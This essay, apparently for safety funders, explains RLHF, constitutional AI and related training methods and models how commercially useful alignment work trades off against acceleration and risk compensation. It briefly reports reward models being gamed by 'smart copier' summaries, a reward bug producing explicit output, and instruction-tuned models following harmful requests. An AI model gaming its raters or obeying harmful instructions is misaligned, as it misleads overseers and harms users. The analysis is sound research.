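# How funders should judge alignment research that mainly makes AI products more useful

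## How alignment techniques became products

AI alignment means trying to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check it. Some philanthropic funders pay for alignment research because they worry about catastrophic risk, the chance that a powerful AI system kills or disempowers people on a very large scale. But a model that does what people ask is also much easier to sell, as well as safer in some respects. Three of the field's best-known techniques (instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional methods) helped turn language models from research curiosities into commercial assistants. A grant for the next technique in that line might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also mostly pay for a better product, which companies have every reason to fund themselves, or hasten the systems the funder is worried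 about.

All three techniques start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model continues the text it is given, which often doesn't answer the user's request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. The paper calls the model's training objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions.

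### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In the early work people wrote the responses by hand. Call the instruction x and the successive tokens of the response y₁, y₂ and so on. The model, π, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to lower this sum:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

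Each token of the good response adds to the loss according to the probability the model assigned it, given the instruction and the response so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a token with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Developers minimise the same kind of sum in pretraining, and only the text differs.

Training a model on demonstrations teaches it to imitate them, which has several limits. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the loss does not distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. The loss also trains the model to imitate the bad demonstrations in the dataset along with the good ones. Finally, somebody has to be able to write a good response, and people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced.

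### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people only need to recognise good outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

To collect feedback, developers have the model write two or more responses to one prompt, and a paid rater picks the best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found a reason to use comparisons rather than marks out of ten: people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and comparisons were almost as useful for training.

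Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). The fitting rests on an assumption about raters, namely that the chance of their preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, whose paper popularised the modern form of RLHF, likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. When the rater has chosen A, the loss for that comparison is

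loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

and training lowers its average over all the comparisons.

Suppose a user wants a two-sentence summary of a news story. Response A is two accurate sentences, and the reward model gives it 2.0. Response B rambles for a paragraph and gets 1.0. With a gap of 1.0, the predicted chance that a rater will choose A is about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B, in which case training pushes the two scores closer together. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only the gap.

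In the last stage the language model becomes the "policy", the thing that reinforcement learning adjusts. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which moves the policy in small steps. The quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

where π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage and E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for charging it. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of response, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned, where the scores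 still mean something.

When β is low, the policy depends almost entirely on the reward model, including its errors. The policy that maximises the expression multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the example above, A's one-point lead multiplies its odds against B by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

### Constitutional methods

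Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, and nobody can read tens of thousands of them and work out their combined effect. Constitutional methods replace much of the human feedback with an AI that judges or revises outputs against written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach, which Anthropic used to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without any human labels for harmfulness.

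The first phase is critique and revision. It starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it assists with almost any request. The researchers gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. People had written about 42,000 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. In the paper's worked example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful in its response, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next they ask for a rewrite that removes the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hacking. They ran this cycle four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the revised responses, using the same supervised method as in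 instruction tuning, and mixed in ordinary helpful responses to keep it useful.

In the AI-feedback phase that follows, the newly trained model writes two responses, labelled A and B, to each harmful prompt. A separate model reads both responses and one of the principles (one is, roughly, to choose the response a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give), then chooses A or B. The researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter, so a 70–30 judgement goes into the data as 70–30. They combine these labels with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and continue exactly as in RLHF. People still write the principles and judge what is helpful.

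Bai and colleagues report that models given too much of this training became harsh towards users or padded their answers with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Why researchers developed them

Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's work on RLHF, began writing about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. One of his essays, Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, used the example of a question-answering system and suggested training an "evaluator", essentially a reward model, to predict people's ratings and do most of the rating for them. His reasons concerned what he called AI control. He thought that training methods with more human involvement were generally better for keeping AI systems under control, and that cheaper feedback would help those methods compete with hands-off ones. The cost of feedback was also holding up experiments on control. He saw it as an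 advantage that the idea was close to problems mainstream machine-learning researchers already cared about, but that closeness also makes such work difficult for funders to judge.

The 2017 paper, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), showed that the idea worked. Raters watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, from Atari games and robot simulations and picked the better one. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had managed to write a suitable reward. Christiano and colleagues linked the work to concerns that AI systems' objectives may not match human values, and argued that a way to communicate what people actually want would be a significant step towards addressing this mismatch. The work had no obvious use in a product. Jan Leike, David Krueger and colleagues then turned the approach into a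 research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which splits alignment into learning what the user wants and training a policy to achieve it.

Capability and safety motives began to mix when researchers applied RLHF to language models. Ziegler and colleagues used it on GPT-2 and described the work as important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, supervised training could not correct the mistakes a model makes when generating its own text, and dialogue in particular needed a better method. They also had in mind more ambitious safety schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, which need models that can converse with people.

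"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) reported mixed results. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to make raters prefer the tuned model to the untuned one 86% of the time. For summarising, 60,000 comparisons produced "smart copiers", models that lifted whole sentences from the source. One explanation is that raters in a hurry used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. During one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and RLHF optimises strongly for whatever reward it is given, so the model learned to write only such text, whatever the prompt.

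A year later Stiennon and colleagues monitored their raters more closely and got much better summaries. They trained models on Reddit posts, using more than 64,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size and running cost.) For a model ten times larger, trained only with supervised learning, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length. The researchers give long-term misalignment as part of their motive. They argue that a summariser's invented facts are low-risk and easy to spot, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems will probably be neither. I don't doubt their sincerity, but a company reading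 the same results would notice that human feedback had substituted for a tenfold increase in model size.

 Some members of the team then set about putting the method into OpenAI's commercial service.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is OpenAI's name for the versions of GPT-3 that came out of that effort. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screening them partly on their ability to spot harmful content. Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. The contractors wrote example responses to some of the prompts, and the supervised dataset contained about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 more prompts and no human labels. The researchers trained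 versions of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. At equal size the gap was wide, and it held against other ways of getting GPT-3 to follow instructions:

| Rival to the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
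|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% (±4) |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% (±4) |

FLAN and T0 are instruction-tuning datasets that other researchers had assembled from public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the datasets' weak results partly to a mismatch with what customers wanted. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, but those made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. So some of InstructGPT's advantage came from product data, which an academic group with the same algorithm would not have had.

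The preference for InstructGPT barely changed when Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that customers had sent to plain GPT-3. They ran this check because the original prompts, which customers had written for earlier models in the InstructGPT family, could have favoured InstructGPT. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, showed much the same preferences. As the second row of the table shows, adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt closed a good part of the gap, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some of the ability before the extra training. Capability, meaning what a system can do when someone works to get the best from it, probably changed much less than default behaviour, and default behaviour matters a great deal to paying customers.

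Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

Safety also improved, but less consistently. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, no fewer without that instruction, and more when prompted to be toxic. Measures of bias did not improve. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first, and the resulting models followed most instructions, including harmful ones.

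RLHF also made the models worse at some public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to use an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. They removed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning stage. They worried that a high tax would tempt developers of very capable systems to skip alignment, a concern unrelated to sales.

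That fits the researchers' stated motive for the whole project. They presented it as one step in a programme to align AI systems in general, using a technique that is a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They conceded that the project did not directly address the problems that arise only with such systems. In a footnote, they acknowledged that companies commonly tune models on human data before deployment, but wrote that those companies do so for a different purpose, to get a model that performs well in their own use case. This fairly describes what the researchers were trying to do, but it gives a funder very little help in judging the work, because the same procedure run on the same data yields the same model for either purpose.

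### Anthropic's assistants

Anthropic's safety research also led it to work on making models helpful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out to train assistants that are helpful, honest and harmless, and collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The two goals conflicted, and a reward model trained mainly on data for one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Training on a mixture of the data taught it to judge both.

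Alignment training made small models perform much worse, a loss known as an "alignment tax." Larger models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, showed "alignment bonuses" instead. They did better than their untuned counterparts on standard language tests when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. The same training also made models already trained on code better at programming. Bai and colleagues observed that aligned models would probably be more user-friendly and deployable, which left little reason to deploy any other kind. This is good news for anyone hoping that industry will adopt safer methods, but it also raises the question of what a charitable grant would add.

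The constitutional paper followed in December 2022 and gave four motives. The researchers wanted to find out whether AI systems can help people supervise other AI systems, since some of those will match or exceed human performance. They also wanted to set out the aims of training in a short list of principles that anyone can read. The other two motives also suited product development. The researchers wanted an assistant that didn't dodge sensitive questions, as Anthropic's earlier one often had, and they wanted to change a model's objective without collecting new human labels. Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and it almost never dodged. However, the crowdworkers had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the comparison favoured the quality that the researchers had set out to improve.

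### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called the system a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods with slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI added these to the InstructGPT dataset. Trainers also ranked alternative replies to train the reward model. The underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year.

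OpenAI said it was offering ChatGPT as a free research preview to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. In the announcement, it credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. It also admitted that ChatGPT was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

Few people at OpenAI seem to have expected ChatGPT's success. According to an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Others had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release and 900 million weekly users by February 2026. People still disagree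 about how much of this success to credit to RLHF rather than to the chat format, the free access and the stronger underlying model, and about how much the release accelerated AI.

In 2023, six years after researchers used RLHF to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, Casper and colleagues reported that it was a key component in training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

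### How developers train models now

Developers have since reworked most parts of the recipe. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model by reversing the algebra above. If the best policy is the original model with each probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, then the reward can be calculated from the two models' probabilities as β log(π/π₀), plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. Substituting this into the reward model's loss gives a loss for training the language model directly. Developers can then train on the raters' comparisons much as they would in instruction tuning, without reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, the method matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue and was much simpler to run.

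Written principles have grown from a list of 16 sentences into long public documents. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both companies also use such texts in training. AI feedback is now an ordinary source of training data.

The biggest addition is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a math problem or writing a program that passes its tests. The result of the check can serve as the reward r in the policy objective, so no rater is needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on this training for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It still used reward models based on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, where there was no answer to check.

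## Differential safety value and how developers respond to safer methods

The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT made the model safer in some respects and far more attractive to customers. A funder considering a similar method has to weigh such effects against each other by estimating the method's differential safety value. This is how much the work reduces catastrophic risk, minus how much it adds, compared with what would have happened without it.

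### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and sometimes the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended what he called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, that meant promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

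Bostrom described advances that help offence and defence equally as "neutral" from a security perspective, except when made by countries judged to be responsible. A method that makes AI systems safer and more powerful in equal measure looks like a neutral advance. But Bostrom also thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help with other threats and because humanity would have to face its dangers eventually. A funder who agrees with him will mind acceleration much less than one who thinks the world needs more time to prepare.

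Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders, including philanthropic ones, in *Differential technology development*. They followed the example of clean energy, where governments had reduced a risk by speeding up some technologies relative to others. They recommended looking at a whole portfolio of technologies and advancing those that make a risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it. A funder can do this only if it can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they found that both are sometimes possible.

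In *Differential Technology Development*, co-author Anders Sandberg gives the examples of carbon capture, which modifies a fossil-fuel power plant to make it less harmful, and solar power, which can replace the plant. RLHF is like carbon capture because it modifies the AI system itself. Sandberg considers AI alignment a very clear case for differential technology development, because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe.

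Sandberg's conditions for success fit commercially useful alignment work less well. He expects the approach to work best when a technology acts directly on the problem and people can judge the result by fairly uncontroversial criteria. It is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict, and a method that makes a language model follow instructions affects almost everything people use language models for. He also thinks it is often a good sign when a technology is unglamorous, but RLHF has been glamorous since ChatGPT.

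Sandberg sees an advantage in having many independent funders, because a good project needs only one of them to recognise its value. But a project that does more harm than good can also get funded if just one of them misjudges it, which becomes more likely as the number of funders grows.

### The alignment tax

A high alignment tax can keep developers from using a safer method. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Paul Christiano distinguished between getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it through research.

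Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation needed to make up the loss, so if the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. A development tax covers researchers, raters and computing. For InstructGPT, he guessed that this tax was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The third tax is the time alignment takes. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, although by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model in three.

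Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch easily. But he pointed out that standard benchmarks don't capture how much easier an aligned model is to use. Alignment made InstructGPT a better product when measured by what customers wanted, so its tax was negative by that measure.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, express the tax as a single number in a model of AI competition. A developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its level of safety is

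s = A · Xˢ^α · p^(−θ)

where Xˢ is the computing power spent on safety, p is performance, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The number θ is the tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s, which stands for the odds of avoiding a disaster. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is −1, doubling performance doubles s. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ could be zero or negative when only safe systems do well in the market. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it were fast and unreliable.

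*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that researchers should look for more alignment methods that also improve AI's performance. The best case it describes is a technique that would eliminate existential risk and improve AI so much that every developer had to adopt it to stay competitive. As with Anthropic's "alignment bonuses", companies would have their own reasons to develop such a technique, and the better products would attract more money into AI.

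### A formula for judging a grant

These considerations can go into one sum. The formula is only a bookkeeping device for comparing grants, with no theory behind it:

V = a₁·B·(1 − r) − a₂·K − W

- V is the differential safety value of the grant, in percentage points of catastrophic risk.
- B is the risk the work would remove if developers went on exactly as before.
- r is the share of B lost to risk compensation, which happens when developers take more risk because an activity has become safer.
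- K is the risk the work adds by bringing dangerous AI closer.
- a₁ and a₂ are the additionality of the two effects, meaning the share of each that would not have occurred, or not as soon, without the grant.
- W is the harm from misleading signals, for instance when the grant leads people to think a company's systems are safer than they are.

Suppose that a project would remove 0.10 percentage points of risk and that developers would use up 40% of this by taking more risk. It also adds 0.02 points by speeding up AI. The grant accounts for 30% of both effects, and the misleading signals cost 0.002 points. Then

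V = 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.018 − 0.006 − 0.002 = +0.010

The grant lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten thousand, and the funder can compare that with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | V |
|---|---|
| None | +0.010 |
| K is 0.06 instead of 0.02 | −0.002 |
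| Developers use up the whole safety gain (r = 1) | −0.008 |
| Companies would have done most of the product work anyway, but not the safety work (a₁ = 0.6, a₂ = 0.1) | +0.032 |
| Companies would have done nearly all of it anyway (a₁ = a₂ = 0.04) | −0.0004 |

When a₁ and a₂ are equal, low additionality shrinks the benefit and the acceleration together, so it can make a good project harmful only through W. W stays the same size because a funder's endorsement may mislead people even about work that would have happened without the grant. In the example, V becomes negative once a₁ and a₂ fall below 0.05. The fourth row of the table describes the most attractive kind of project, in which the grant pays for safety work that nobody else would do and the commercial part would have happened anyway.

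It is easy to count the same risk as both risk compensation (r) and acceleration (K). If RLHF makes a company comfortable releasing a model it would otherwise have held back, the extra risk belongs in r. If RLHF brings in revenue that pays for a larger model, the extra risk belongs in K. There is little agreement on how large K is for actual projects, but there is a separate theory of r.

### When developers use up the safety gain

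Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies competition between AI developers, introduces the theory with a puzzle. In it, researchers make a breakthrough that lets companies align many of their AI systems at fairly low cost, and every company learns to use it. Yet a few years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

The puzzle illustrates the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues set out in a 2022 working paper. Each level of safety has a maximum performance that a company can reach, and these points form a curve. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, which is worth more if no disaster happens. A breakthrough moves the whole curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. But companies can use the added safety to build a more ambitious system instead, and competition pushes them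 to do so.

A toy developer with no rivals at all is enough to show the effect. Let p be the performance it chooses and t the state of safety technology, and let the chance of disaster be p/t. The developer gets p if all goes well and nothing after a disaster, so it maximises

p(1 − p/t) = p − p²/t

An extra unit of performance adds 1 − 2p/t to the developer's expected payoff. This falls to zero at p = t/2, so that is the developer's best choice, and it makes the chance of disaster (t/2)/t = 1/2. If safety researchers double t from 1 to 2, the developer doubles p from 0.5 to 1, and the chance of disaster is still 1/2. The developer's expected payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, but the safety research hasn't reduced the risk to anyone else the disaster would harm.

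Now suppose the developer can't raise p above 0.5, perhaps because it has run out of computing power. With t at 1, it chooses 0.5, as before. When t rises to 1.2, it would like to choose 0.6 but can't, so the risk falls to 0.5/1.2, or about 42%. If t started at 0.9 instead, the developer would choose 0.45, then raise p to the limit of 0.5 when t rose to 1.2. The risk would again fall from 50% to about 42%, but it would have fallen to 37.5% if the developer had stayed at 0.45. Compensation has cancelled a third of the possible gain, so r is 1/3.

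The full model behaves in a similar way. Modeling Cooperation uses a plot of total safety to explain that modest improvements in safety methods may achieve nothing until companies reach a "performance boundary", beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Careless companies are likely to be there already, since they have pushed performance as far as they can afford. Oddly, then, better safety methods may help most when companies don't care much about safety. If companies are somewhat careful and so well short of the boundary, only large improvements are sure to help.

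In some versions of Modeling Cooperation's model, a safety improvement can raise total risk, but this requires restrictive assumptions, and the group considers it highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement pushes the performance boundary outwards, as commercially useful alignment work might well do. In that case, even companies at the boundary would compensate somewhat, though probably less than companies far from it. Modeling Cooperation still thinks safety research may be extremely important, but concludes that technical research may not be enough by itself.

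*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the same subject, works through the case of a single AI company and finds that safety research can also backfire without any competition. In the essay's model, C stands for capabilities, S for the amount of safety work and k for how much better the company's people consider life without AI than an AI catastrophe. The company maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

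where the first factor is the chance of survival and the second is the payoff if the world survives. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. If k is zero, the chance of survival is always e^(−1), about 37%, and the result is the same as for the toy developer above. If k is positive, which the essay considers the more typical case, extra safety work can make things worse. With very poor safety methods the company builds nothing dangerous, because it has something to lose. Better methods tempt it to start. The chance of an accident also rose when aeroplanes became good enough for people to fly in them, since hardly anybody would fly if they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes.

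A limit on C changes this as well. Take k = 1 and suppose that C can't exceed 3:

| Safety work (S) | Capabilities chosen (C) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 12 | 3 | 22% |

Risk rises until the company reaches the limit and then falls, as it did with aeroplanes. So r depends on how far a company is holding back from what it would do if safety were no concern. One reader commented on the essay that AI companies weren't holding back much, in which case safety work is simply good. The author largely agreed about the systems of the time but expected companies to hold back more as systems became more powerful and dangerous. A funder can't settle this question permanently, because a company that has built a system it doesn't dare release has plenty of room to compensate.

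The evidence from other fields is mixed. Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and studies of NASCAR racing, where a little extra speed can decide a race, have found especially strong compensation. Many other studies found little or none. According to the essay, compensation is probably usually partial. It also takes time, so even if a company eventually uses up the whole gain, the risk is lower until it does.

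For funders, the most useful advice in *Notes on risk compensation* is to prefer work that makes a system much safer if a company would have deployed it anyway, but doesn't do the same for a more capable system that the company was afraid to deploy. By this standard, instruction tuning for next month's chatbot looks better than a method for controlling superhuman AI, although the latter is the purpose of long-term alignment research. The essay acknowledges many other reasons to work on the most capable systems. One is that fewer people are doing so, which makes a company less likely to cut its own safety work in response.

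### When developers have a safety budget

In the models above, developers can trade a safety gain for more performance. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes developers who give up a limited amount of usefulness, called the safety budget, for safety. Researchers can then reduce risk by improving the technology so that each sacrifice of usefulness yields more safety, or somebody can get the developer to sacrifice more.

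This assumption matters a lot in the toy model. Suppose the developer's limit is still 0.5 but it has agreed to give up 0.1 of performance, so it chooses p = 0.4. With t at 1, the chance of disaster is 40%. Raising t to 1.2 lowers it to 33%, because the developer keeps p at 0.4. Keeping t at 1 and giving up 0.2 of performance instead would lower it to 30%. Raising t always reduces the risk from a developer that gives up a fixed amount of performance, whereas a developer that optimises freely below the limit gains performance and remains just as dangerous.

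Redwood Research considers two kinds of developer. The first is reasonable but rushed. It shares the funder's values and beliefs, and it keeps going only because, for example, a competitor is a year behind and would be disastrous in the lead. This developer may use a safer method to move faster, accepting a little more risk from its own system to reduce the risk from the competitor's. The funder would do the same in its place, so the faster pace is not necessarily a loss. A funder who applied r to the developer's own accidents and ignored everyone else's would undervalue the method.

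The other kind of developer cares less about the risk than the funder does but makes concessions to people who care more. For example, employees might threaten to leave unless the company takes certain precautions. If the company will spend only a fixed amount and the employees choose the precautions, they will pick those that reduce risk most for the money. A cheaper safety technique lets them ask for more precautions within the same budget.

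The model fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs about safety differ from the funder's. A company that wants to calm its staff will choose whatever calms them with the least burden on the company. One that faces outside risk assessors will work on whatever the assessors can justify to their own audience. A regulator may require specific measures chosen years in advance, partly because they were easy to verify. In each case, a technique can greatly improve safety with little loss of usefulness and still go unused. Redwood Research considers such cases plausibly more important than the simple ones.

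B therefore depends on who is asking the company for safety and what they can check. Redwood Research recommends paying more attention to methods that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them work. This is one reason it is interested in AI control, meaning safeguards that limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned. Outsiders can test these safeguards more robustly than they can test alignment. The post's author still expects techniques that require little sacrifice, put in place by a few concerned people inside AI companies, to be a reasonably likely source of risk reduction, but has become more interested in getting companies to make larger sacrifices.

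### What happens in a race

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the winner's level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy all the value for everyone. In the original version, a team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the best performer always wins. Adding safety therefore lowers a team's performance relative to its rivals. The model's most surprising result is that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, if they are sufficiently hostile to one another.

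In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found that this result holds only in races where a tiny advantage practically guarantees victory. When luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. They also found that the danger grows when the losers' systems can cause disasters too, since each team then has a reason to rely on the others' precautions.

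The model of Jensen and colleagues gives only qualified support to the idea that a funder could escape the race by helping the most careful company. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because its rivals become unable to compete and it can spend its cheap resources on safety. A subsidy to a developer much more safety-conscious than its competitors also typically helps, but if the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often reduces safety. By contrast, Redwood Research argues that a reasonable developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, since further progress is worth less to it, though the effect weakens as advances leak to other companies. Commercially useful alignment work is partly a subsidy to whichever company uses it first, so a funder would need to be confident that this company is far more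 careful than the rest.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studied how fast competing companies would go through the most dangerous stage of AI development. In the model, this stage begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous, so slower progress usually helps. But a company that slows down may lose the commercial prize to a rival, and if it speeds up, it bears only part of the danger it creates.

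In Gan's main example, three racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the pace that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, but could still race, the chance would fall only to about 54%. Competition for the prize explains more of the gap between the racing and jointly optimal outcomes than the companies' disregard for shared danger does, although its share depends on the assumed risk and on which of the two forces is removed first.

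Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. With these figures, acceleration could weigh heavily in a funder's calculation. At the racing pace in the example, a month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, so the K of 0.02 in the invented grant would correspond to about seven hours. Someone who thinks the overall risk is far lower than 75% should expect a month to matter much less.

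Gan also found that when one company holds back alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Voluntary safety agreements that don't limit speed have a similar weakness in the model. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. According to Gan, the audits could lower risk by encouraging safety work, but each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

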